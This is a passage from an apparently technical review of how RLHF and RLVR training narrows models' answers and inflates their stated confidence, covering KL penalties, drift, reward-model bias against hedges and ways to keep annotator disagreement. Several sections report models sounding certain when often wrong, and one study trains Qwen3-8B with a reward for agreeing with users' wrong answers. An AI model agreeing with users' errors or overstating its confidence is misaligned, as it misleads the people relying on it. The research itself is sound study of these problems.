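If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the best policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore does not shift the best policy towards the less likely answer. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise this case because it is the normal one in RLVR, where every correct answer receives a reward of 1.

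Suppose a reference model solves a maths problem by a familiar method 45% of the time and by an unusual but valid method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is almost never wrong. It uses the familiar method 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%, so both shares double and their ratio stays at nine to one.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on what one wants to preserve. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if every high-reward reply has a high probability, and a 90–10 split fails that standard. Dymetman treats the same distribution as the ideal and calls it the filtered model, meaning the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. GX-Chen's standard makes more sense for someone who wants many different proofs or stories, but Dymetman's is usually better for preserving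 uncertainty, since a model that assigns one reading of a question nine times the probability of another should not present them as equally likely.

His standard is only as good as the reference model, though. In RLHF, the reference has normally been through supervised fine-tuning and may already have lost much of the base model's variety. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so it can slow further loss but can't restore an answer that supervised fine-tuning has made rare.

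An answer that the reference model considers less likely can become the more likely one only if its reward is higher, and whether it does then depends on $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model strongly favoured the lower-scoring one (log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95). The two are equally likely under the best policy when the difference in reward equals $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability, which gives $\beta = 0.25/1.9$, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the preference did switch to the higher-scoring answer between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Both answers are common only within a narrow range of $\beta$. By the same formula, the higher-scoring answer is 22 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.05$ and about ten billion times as likely at $\beta = 0.01$.

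### Would a different penalty help?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. This suggests that developers could prevent collapse by switching to a forward KL penalty.

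GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. The textbook picture depends on the bell curve's inability to have two peaks. A more flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence, as they show with a simple simulation. Moreover, a forward KL penalty does not make training equivalent to minimising a forward KL towards some fixed target. It leads to a different best policy,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

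where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy can also be concentrated or spread out, depending on $\beta$ and the rewards. With equal rewards it leaves the ratio between two answers as it was, so a neglected answer gains nothing here either.

They conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities matter more than the type of KL. They are right about the direction, but they understate how much the two penalties differ in degree. In the 60–40 example with $\beta = 0.1$, the forward KL gives 89–11 and the reverse KL gives 98–2. With $\beta = 0.01$, the minority answer keeps 1.2% under the forward KL, or about one in 80 samples, while the odds against it under the reverse KL are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one. As $\beta$ falls, the minority's share shrinks roughly in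 proportion to $\beta$ under the forward KL and exponentially in $1/\beta$ under the reverse KL.

It isn't always clear which of these penalties a developer is using. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, the dominant algorithm for RLVR, may in practice estimate the forward KL, although its designers intended the reverse KL. They also propose correcting the rewards themselves. A later section covers this and other altered objectives.

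### Does every answer keep some probability?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues the opposite, that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse, and also offers a proof. Its method trains one model to write subtle errors into maths solutions and another to catch them, and the first model is meant to keep producing many kinds of error. An appendix derives the same formula for the best policy. Because the exponential in that formula is always positive, every reply that the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero, and the paper concludes that the policy can't collapse onto one reply or a few.

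The proof is correct, but its conclusion counts an answer as surviving if its probability is above zero. An answer with one chance in $4 \times 10^{17}$ meets that standard, but in practice no user will ever see it. In Juneja and colleagues' setup, for example, an error receives a reward of 1 if it gets past the checker and 0 if it is caught, and the KL penalty and an added entropy bonus are both weighted at 0.01. Suppose two errors are equally likely under the reference model, but one always gets past the checker and the other never does. Against a fixed checker, the best policy makes the successful error $e^{50}$ times as likely as the other, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates near the highest-scoring replies as the coefficient approaches zero.

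For a model's uncertainty to be useful, its answers must stay probable enough to appear in a reasonable number of samples. The KL penalty guarantees this only if $\beta$ is not small compared with the differences in reward.

### Collapse during optimisation

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among them, but models trained with RLVR often lose variety even among correct answers. The formula can't account for this because it describes the best policy, not the training process. Three papers offer explanations based on that process.

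Dymetman starts from the fact that a correct-or-incorrect reward is the same whether a model always gives one correct answer or varies among several. Only the KL penalty favours keeping them all, and a small $\beta$ makes its effect very weak. Suppose the reference model assigns two correct answers equal probability. If two policies are always right, the one that gives both answers equally often scores $\beta \ln 2$ higher than the one that gives only the first. With $\beta = 0.001$ that is 0.0007, so the objective favours repeating one answer if doing so raises accuracy by even 0.1 percentage points.

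Repeating one answer is also easier to learn. The model only has to make each token of a single sequence likely, whereas matching the filtered model requires the right proportions at every point where correct answers diverge. Dymetman shows the effect in a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences correct. But the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last and can't represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six correct sequences that use two different tokens, which the toy model almost never produces.

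The same toy model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but it would have been much less accurate. One of Dymetman's two comparison policies, which he fitted directly to the filtered model, is correct only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the 35% of the untrained model. In this example, the model is accurate because it collapses. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Large language models, unlike the toy model, condition on all the tokens they have generated so far, so a later remark in the paper may matter more for them. When he let the toy model condition on both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, it still collapsed at small $\beta$. The pressure towards accuracy early in training drove it to a single answer before it could reach the better solution. Starting from a model trained with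 a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

Variety can also disappear when nothing favours one correct answer over another. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each update draws one of them from the policy and moves the policy a tenth of the way towards it. From 50–50, the first update leads to 55–45 or 45–55 with equal chance. The average over many runs stays at 50–50, but any single run moves randomly, and the closer it gets to one answer, the less often it draws the other. The chance that two samples disagree falls on average by 1% of its current value per update, from 50% to 18% after 100 updates and 0.3% after 500. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

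In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyzed training without a KL penalty. Their single-layer transformer had to find a path between two points in a network of 100 points, and it earned a reward of 1 for any valid path. They proved that this training amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model happens to produce. They also proved that once the model stops making mistakes, its choices among valid next steps become less even on average, and never more even.

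The model in the experiment kept losing variety after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. The researchers drew 100 samples per problem and counted the distinct correct paths, and by the end there was only one. Continued training then also lowered accuracy on new problems. With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths, but its training accuracy levelled off below 100%, and stronger penalties lowered it further. The model was very small, the task was artificial, and the proof assumes that each step depends only on the current point and the destination. Still, the work establishes that a model can end up with only one correct answer even when every correct answer earns the same reward.

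In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied drift in isolation. They repeatedly had a model sample replies and trained it on all of them, good or bad. The average update is zero because the model is learning to imitate itself, but sampling adds noise to each update. They proved that this noise lowers the expected entropy, an effect they call variance accumulation. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's weights along each update, so that a random step in one direction loses more entropy than the opposite step gains. This condition holds for the two-answer example above but may not hold everywhere in a large network.

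They also tested a less obvious prediction of the theory, that entropy should still fall on average when every sampled reply is penalised, because the noise is just as large when the updates point the other way. If the usual explanation were complete, and entropy fell only because likely replies get reinforced more often, this penalty should raise entropy. They report that their experiment agreed with the theory.

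For reinforcement learning itself, the researchers have experimental evidence, but no proof, that noise in the updates contributes to the loss of entropy. Techniques that reduce this noise, which developers already use to keep training stable, also slowed the loss of entropy, while reward on the training problems ended up similar. One would expect this if noise were a cause, but the techniques also change other aspects of training.

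Some of the fall in entropy reflects rising accuracy, because wrong replies in these experiments usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. The best policy for a correct-or-incorrect reward leaves the entropy among correct replies unchanged, so any decline there must come from the way training proceeds.

A KL penalty therefore affects variety differently in RLVR and RLHF. In RLVR, it is the only part of the objective that favours variety among correct answers, so when a recipe sets $\beta$ to zero, nothing in the objective counteracts drift. In RLHF, learned rewards differ between almost any two replies, so a small penalty still allows the model to concentrate on one answer.

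Repeating a training run with different random seeds could help distinguish the causes. If annotators favour one answer 60–40 and $\beta$ is small, every run should settle on the majority answer. If the rewards are equal and drift causes the concentration, separate runs should settle on different answers, each about as often as the starting model gave it. Together, these models would still reflect the original uncertainty, even though each one would seem sure.

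## Why reward models favour confident wording

RLHF can also make a model's wording overconfident. If the reward model scores "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" below "It's Nouakchott", training removes the hedge, even when the model often gets such questions wrong. A small difference in score is enough when the KL penalty is weak.

A model can become overconfident in this way even if its answers vary. It could name two different capitals for the same country across a hundred samples and sound certain each time.

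### The penalty on hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how wording affected the scores from an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities and varied the reply across 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, while replies with a strengthener, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82 and replies with a weakener, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", scored −1.86.

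This reward model scored plain replies highest, emphatic ones well below them, and hedged ones lowest, so it did not favour confident language in general. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps mean that a plain reply beats a hedged one 99.7% of the time and an emphatic one 96% of the time, while an emphatic reply beats a hedged one 94% of the time.

That ranking fits the behaviour of the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, which rarely marked their confidence unless the prompt asked for it. When it did, a plain statement was not enough, and six of the nine used strengtheners more often than weakeners. Forty-seven percent of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF version did the reverse.

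Plain wording can mislead people as much as emphatic wording. In one of the paper's experiments, 25 participants saw hard questions about capitals, each with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on it equally often when the opening was plain or emphatic, nearly 90% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain to users even if it never says it is certain.

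Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. In the first 20 rounds, some groups saw five confident wrong answers and others saw five needlessly hedged right answers. In the later, well-calibrated rounds, participants made the right choice 86% of the time after the confident wrong answers and 98% of the time after the hedged right ones. The groups were small and all American, but the gap suggests that people recover more slowly from overconfident answers than from overly cautious ones.

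Newer reward models also favour confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to right and wrong answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one, but every model tested significantly preferred the direct version. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias by finding a direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct wording and correcting for it.

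### Confidence scores attached to replies

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They used RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A system prompt asked for a reply followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers then added the scores themselves, drawing high ones at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, so they could compare two copies of the same reply that differed only in the score.

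The reward model ArmoRM preferred the copy with a high confidence score 97% of the time for the better reply in a pair, which is reasonable, but also 87% of the time for the worse reply. When neither reply had a confidence score, ArmoRM picked the better one in 92% of pairs. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply had a high one, it picked the worse reply in 59% of pairs.

The strength of the bias varied between models and depended on the system prompt. Across twelve of the models Leng and colleagues tested, the high-confidence copy of the worse reply won between 55% and 94% of the time. Without the prompt that explained the scale, ArmoRM's figure fell from 87% to 53%, and two of the twelve models preferred low scores.

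Reward models may prefer high confidence scores partly because low ones look odd beside a good reply. One example in the paper is a sensible paragraph on how to clean a car, followed by "Confidence: 2". The prompt asked for confidence in the reply's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a low number can read as an admission that the reply is poor. The test shows that a reward model can't be trusted to score stated confidence correctly, but the test may exaggerate the bias against ordinary, well-placed hedges.

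### How much RLHF raised stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models state more confidence by comparing two released models with their supervised versions. The confidence scores the supervised models gave themselves were more spread out, while those of the RLHF and DPO models were concentrated near the top of the scale.

Their own training runs allow a more exact estimate. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard algorithm for RLHF, and tested both on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. On that assumption, stated confidence rose after PPO in all 24 comparisons. The average rose only from 94.5% to 95.6%, but the supervised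 models were already close to the top of the scale.

After ordinary PPO, ECE rose in 11 of the paper's comparisons and fell in 13, so the results table doesn't support the paper's statement that PPO worsened calibration by raising ECE. Accuracy usually rose, often by more than stated confidence. For Llama on grade-school maths with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence stayed near 100%, so calibration improved.

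Another run gives stronger evidence that the policy learns the reward model's bias. In ordinary PPO, none of the training prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model never evaluated one. When the researchers added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, Llama's stated confidence rose to about 99%. On three of the 12 tests, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, the value a model would get if it always stated the same number.

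Mistral changed much less, reaching about 97%. Its run had five times the KL coefficient and a fifth of the learning rate, so it probably stayed closer to its starting point.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO, neither of which needs labels for correct answers. PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers took existing preference pairs, kept those with a clear difference in quality where the data allowed it, and made a high-confidence copy and a low-confidence copy of each reply. They then fine-tuned the reward model with the loss

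$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected replies, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores. The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of a good reply and lowers the score of a bad one.

After this training, Llama's reward model preferred high confidence for 38% of worse replies, down from 94%. But its preference for high confidence also fell for better replies, from 97% to 64%, when it should have stayed high. The model still ranked ordinary pairs as well as before. Deciding whether a single reply deserves high confidence is harder than choosing the better of two, because there is no other reply to compare it with.

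PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence score from the reply, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that reward with a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1 and $w$ is set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 earns 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. A reply that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

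This formula rewards confidence in good replies, but not accurate degrees of confidence. Suppose a reply has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below it. The expected adjustment is $0.4\,(s - 0.5)$, which is highest at $s = 1$, so the formula favours claiming certainty. PPO-M doesn't specify how to reward an accurate confidence of 60% either, since it trains only on scores of 0–3 and 7–10. Proper scoring rules, which a later section covers, solve this problem where someone can check the answers.

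PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although preference training determines only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt. A reply can therefore score above the running average because it is good, or because the reward model gives high scores to all replies to that prompt.

The table averages the paper's results over the six question sets and both ways of answering.

| Training | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, Mistral | AUROC, Mistral |
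|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Both repairs lower the calibration error, but neither does much for discrimination, so a user would still struggle to tell which answers to distrust. An AUROC of 0.56 is little better than chance and the same as before any reinforcement learning. The repairs mostly lower the models' stated confidence across all answers. By the same estimate as before, Llama's average stated confidence falls from 95% after PPO to 92% with PPO-M and 87% with PPO-C, while its accuracy stays near 60%.

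The repairs cost little in other respects. Scores on two tests of chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

A version for DPO did better. Leng and colleagues added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss and continued training a Mistral model already trained with DPO. Average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. Ordinary DPO on the same data produced more than half of the fall in ECE, so part of that improvement came from the extra data. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the new terms.

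### A reward for agreement and certainty

A reward can also favour confident wording directly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used such a reward to train Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already been instruction-tuned. Sahoo compared three versions of the model: as released, after supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and after reinforcement learning with a reward for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

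In each prompt of the sycophantic condition, Sahoo proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting the answer, and earned 0.2 for any other reply. It earned up to 0.5 more for using words such as "definitely" and "certainly". The KL coefficient was 0.1. Sahoo then tested all three models on 1,000 MMLU questions and measured their confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

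| Condition | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Supervised on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Sycophantic reward | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The differences are in the predicted direction but far from significant. The sycophantic model's ECE was 0.006 above that of the released model ($p = 0.38$) and 0.005 above that of the supervised one ($p = 0.41$). Sahoo acknowledges this and estimates that detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The experiment did not produce the "collapse" in the title, which is a prediction about stronger training.

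The result is also only weak evidence that such rewards are harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so the reward had to overcome a strong existing tendency. The rising training loss shows that the model changed, but not how often it had begun to agree with planted answers. The test questions contained no planted answers, and Sahoo did not ask the models to state their confidence, although the reward partly favoured confident wording. The probabilities of the answer letters could stay almost the same while the model's wording became much more certain.

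Matrix scaling, a simple correction that adjusts the four letter probabilities with 20 fitted numbers, removed most of the sycophantic model's calibration error. Sahoo fitted the numbers on 200 questions and tested them on the other 800. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 in the released model, so the sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the released one. The supervised model reached 0.037. Sahoo interprets the remaining gap of 0.005 between the sycophantic and supervised models as a lasting trace of the sycophantic reward, but a gap that small could easily be noise.

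### Where the penalty comes from

Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty. They examined four preference datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model and found weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts. These differences are statistically significant but small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic.

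They are also much smaller than the reward model's penalty, which implies that a plain reply wins 99.7% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because replies in the datasets differ in many ways besides hedging, which dilutes its effect, while the reward model test varied only the wording. Still, the datasets alone don't show that annotators dislike hedges nearly as much as the reward model penalises them.

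Annotators could also produce a penalty without disliking hedges at all. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of chat models, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%. Suppose annotators care only about correctness and pick at random when both replies are right or both are wrong. If they compare a random answer of each kind, they will prefer the confident one in

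$$0.53 \times 0.68 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.53 \times 0.32 + 0.47 \times 0.68) \approx 0.605$$

of cases. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones would learn this 60–40 preference as a preference for confident wording. As the previous section showed, a policy that starts at 50–50 then uses the preferred wording about 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

A reward model that scores hedged answers lower would be correct on average, because those answers tend to be worse. But removing a hedge raises the score without improving the answer. People's reliance on confident answers is similarly ambiguous. In Zhou and colleagues' games, relying on a wrong answer lost participants a point, so avoiding hedged answers was sensible and is little evidence that they disliked the wording.

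A third possibility is that the reward model had the association before it was trained on preferences. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which has already learned how people use words such as "maybe" and "certainly". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) therefore looks for biases in pretraining and instruction-tuning data as well as in human feedback. The bias towards high confidence scores fits this explanation well. Preference datasets contain hardly any such scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so the reward model can't have learned directly from annotators that a 9 is better than a 2 and must have generalised from something else.

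All three explanations predict that a reward model will prefer a confident version of a reply to a hedged one, so testing the model on such pairs can't distinguish between them. The same test on annotators would be more informative, especially if half of them knew whether the answer was correct. Annotators who dislike hedges would still prefer the confident version of an answer they knew was wrong, while annotators who treat hedges as a sign of error would have no reason to.

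Retraining the reward model could test the other two explanations. If the penalty for hedging disappears when hedged and plain replies in the training data are correct equally often, it came from the correlation with quality. If it remains after researchers remove every expression of confidence from the data, it came from the underlying language model.

The right fix depends on why reward models penalise hedging. Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognise their bias against uncertainty, which would help if annotators dislike hedges. It would do little if the reward model learned the penalty because hedged replies really are wrong more often, since even annotators who judged every reply correctly would still rate hedged replies lower on average. In that case, developers would need to balance the data or give the reward model a better way to check facts.

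## Keeping annotators' disagreement in the reward

Better fact-checking would not help with questions on which informed people disagree. Preference data often omit that disagreement because developers ask only one annotator per comparison or reduce several votes to a single winner.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, want developers to recruit a deliberately varied pool of annotators and publish every judgment. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and they argue that the variation is worth keeping for its own sake, not just because it may improve a model. They rely partly on a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. They also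 found that training on aggregated labels rewards a decisive reply as much when annotators are split as when they agree, which gives a model no incentive to be less decisive on contested questions.

### What each label keeps

Suppose ten annotators compare two replies, A and B, and six prefer A. The label determines how much of this split reaches the reward model.

| Label | What it keeps of the 6–4 split |
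|---|---|
| Unanimous comparisons only | Nothing, because the dataset leaves this comparison out |
| Majority vote | That A won, but not by how much |
| Average rating of each reply | The gap between the averages, but not how far apart people were |
| Soft label | That 60% preferred A, but not who they were |
| Separate labels with annotator identities | The 60% share, and whether the same people dissent elsewhere |

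The label determines the reward gap $g$ between A and B. With a majority label, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. It keeps falling as $g$ grows, so training pushes the two scores apart whether the vote was 6–4 or 10–0. This is probably one reason for the equal rewards that Zhang and colleagues found. With a soft label, the loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(g)-0.4\log(1-\sigma(g)),$$

which is lowest at the gap of about 0.405 that reproduces the actual split. Ten separate votes lead to the same gap, because six terms of the loss pull it up and four pull it down. Separate labels therefore add little to a soft label unless the developer also uses the annotators' identities.

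A soft label of 0.6 may come from two groups with strong opposing views or from ten people who hardly care. Average ratings are ambiguous too. Six ratings of 4 and four of 2 average 3.2, but so do eight ratings of 3 and two of 4, which reflect much less disagreement. Soft labels also preserve disagreement only in the reward model, since policy training can turn a 60–40 preference there into a 98–2 split in the policy's outputs.

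Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained some reward models on soft labels and others on majority labels. With MultiPref data and a 3-billion-parameter model, soft labels gave better probabilities on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (a Brier score of 0.236 against 0.295). Majority labels did better on RewardBench, where one reply in each pair is meant to be clearly better (0.194 against 0.209). With another dataset, HelpSteer3, soft labels had the better Brier score on both benchmarks, so their advantage was more consistent when the task was to predict what people prefer.

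### Five ways to train on divided ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 replies that a model without safety filtering gave to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each reply on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings, trained seven models on each with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' replies.

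| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating per reply | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which majority voting destroys. But averaging each reply's ratings into one number worked about as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average takes dissenting ratings into account. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 5 have a majority of 1 but an average of 2.3. The result is therefore good evidence that dissenting ratings contain information about toxicity, but not that a model benefits from keeping the ratings separate.

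The result for unanimous ratings was probably poor simply because there were so few of them. If raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 replies, only about 260 were left for training. Keeping all the ratings gave 5,475 training judgments.

The experiment also measured toxicity, not uncertainty. Each model gave only its most likely reply to each prompt, so the results don't show whether any of them would still give varied answers or acknowledge that people disagree.

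### Hidden context

A single score per reply can misrepresent annotators' disagreement even if the labels record it exactly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) attribute this to hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the annotator's values or whether they were judging helpfulness or safety. As Wang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Diffusion Reward Models*, Bradley-Terry training on such data implicitly ranks replies by Borda count instead of by their average value to annotators. The Borda count is a voting rule that adds up how often each candidate beats each of the others.

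The reason is easiest to see when annotators compare every pair of replies to a prompt equally often. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score $r(a)$ is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(c)\bigr)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of the score for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score.

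This can reverse a majority. For example, if six annotators rank A above B above C and the other four rank B above C above A, then 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, so B gets the higher score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, whereas it would have predicted 60% without C in the data.

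Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply, and the chance of preferring one reply to another is the chance that a random draw from its distribution is higher:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can fit all three splits in the example almost exactly by giving A a wide spread and giving B and C narrow spreads close together. A wide spread for A is also the right description, since six people like it best and four like it least.

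But the normal distribution has only one peak, so it places most of A's scores in the middle, where no annotator would put them. Wang and colleagues therefore draw possible scores for a reply from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample step by step and doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. They report that the resulting distributions had more distinct peaks where repeated human annotations differed more.

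### What comparisons cannot reveal

When a reward has a spread, comparisons alone may not determine how wide that spread is. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, a 60–40 split fits both a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

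Annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, so this constant could differ from one prompt to the next. If it does, the learned spread can't be used to tell which of two prompts is more contested. Collecting more replies per prompt helps to estimate their relative means and spreads. Two replies give only one share to fit, and it takes at least four to give as many shares as unknowns.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with additional labels that record whether each reply passes a low and a high quality threshold, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing them, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

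$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a reply that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated them with another reward model or with a language model as judge. Each reply received one label from one source, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard that source is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

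The results fit this concern. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, adding labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better reply. On PPE-P, which tests how well a model predicts human preferences, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, below the 59.3% that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with soft labels reached.

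### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which always prefers one reply to the other. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the share of reward functions that prefer one reply equals the share of annotators who do. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the predicted share is

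$$\hat p(y_1,y_2)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\bigl[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)\bigr],$$

and the calibration error is the average squared difference between this and the true share. For the 6–4 split, five equally weighted functions are enough if three of them prefer A.

Unlike a soft label, multiple reward functions can preserve annotators' disagreement through policy training. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward function and picks one at random for each request. Even if every policy always gives the reply its reward function scores highest, A still appears 60% of the time.

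But each user still gets one confident reply, so the disagreement is visible only across many conversations. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing several policies' replies together or combining them into one statement, which would let a single user see that opinions differ.

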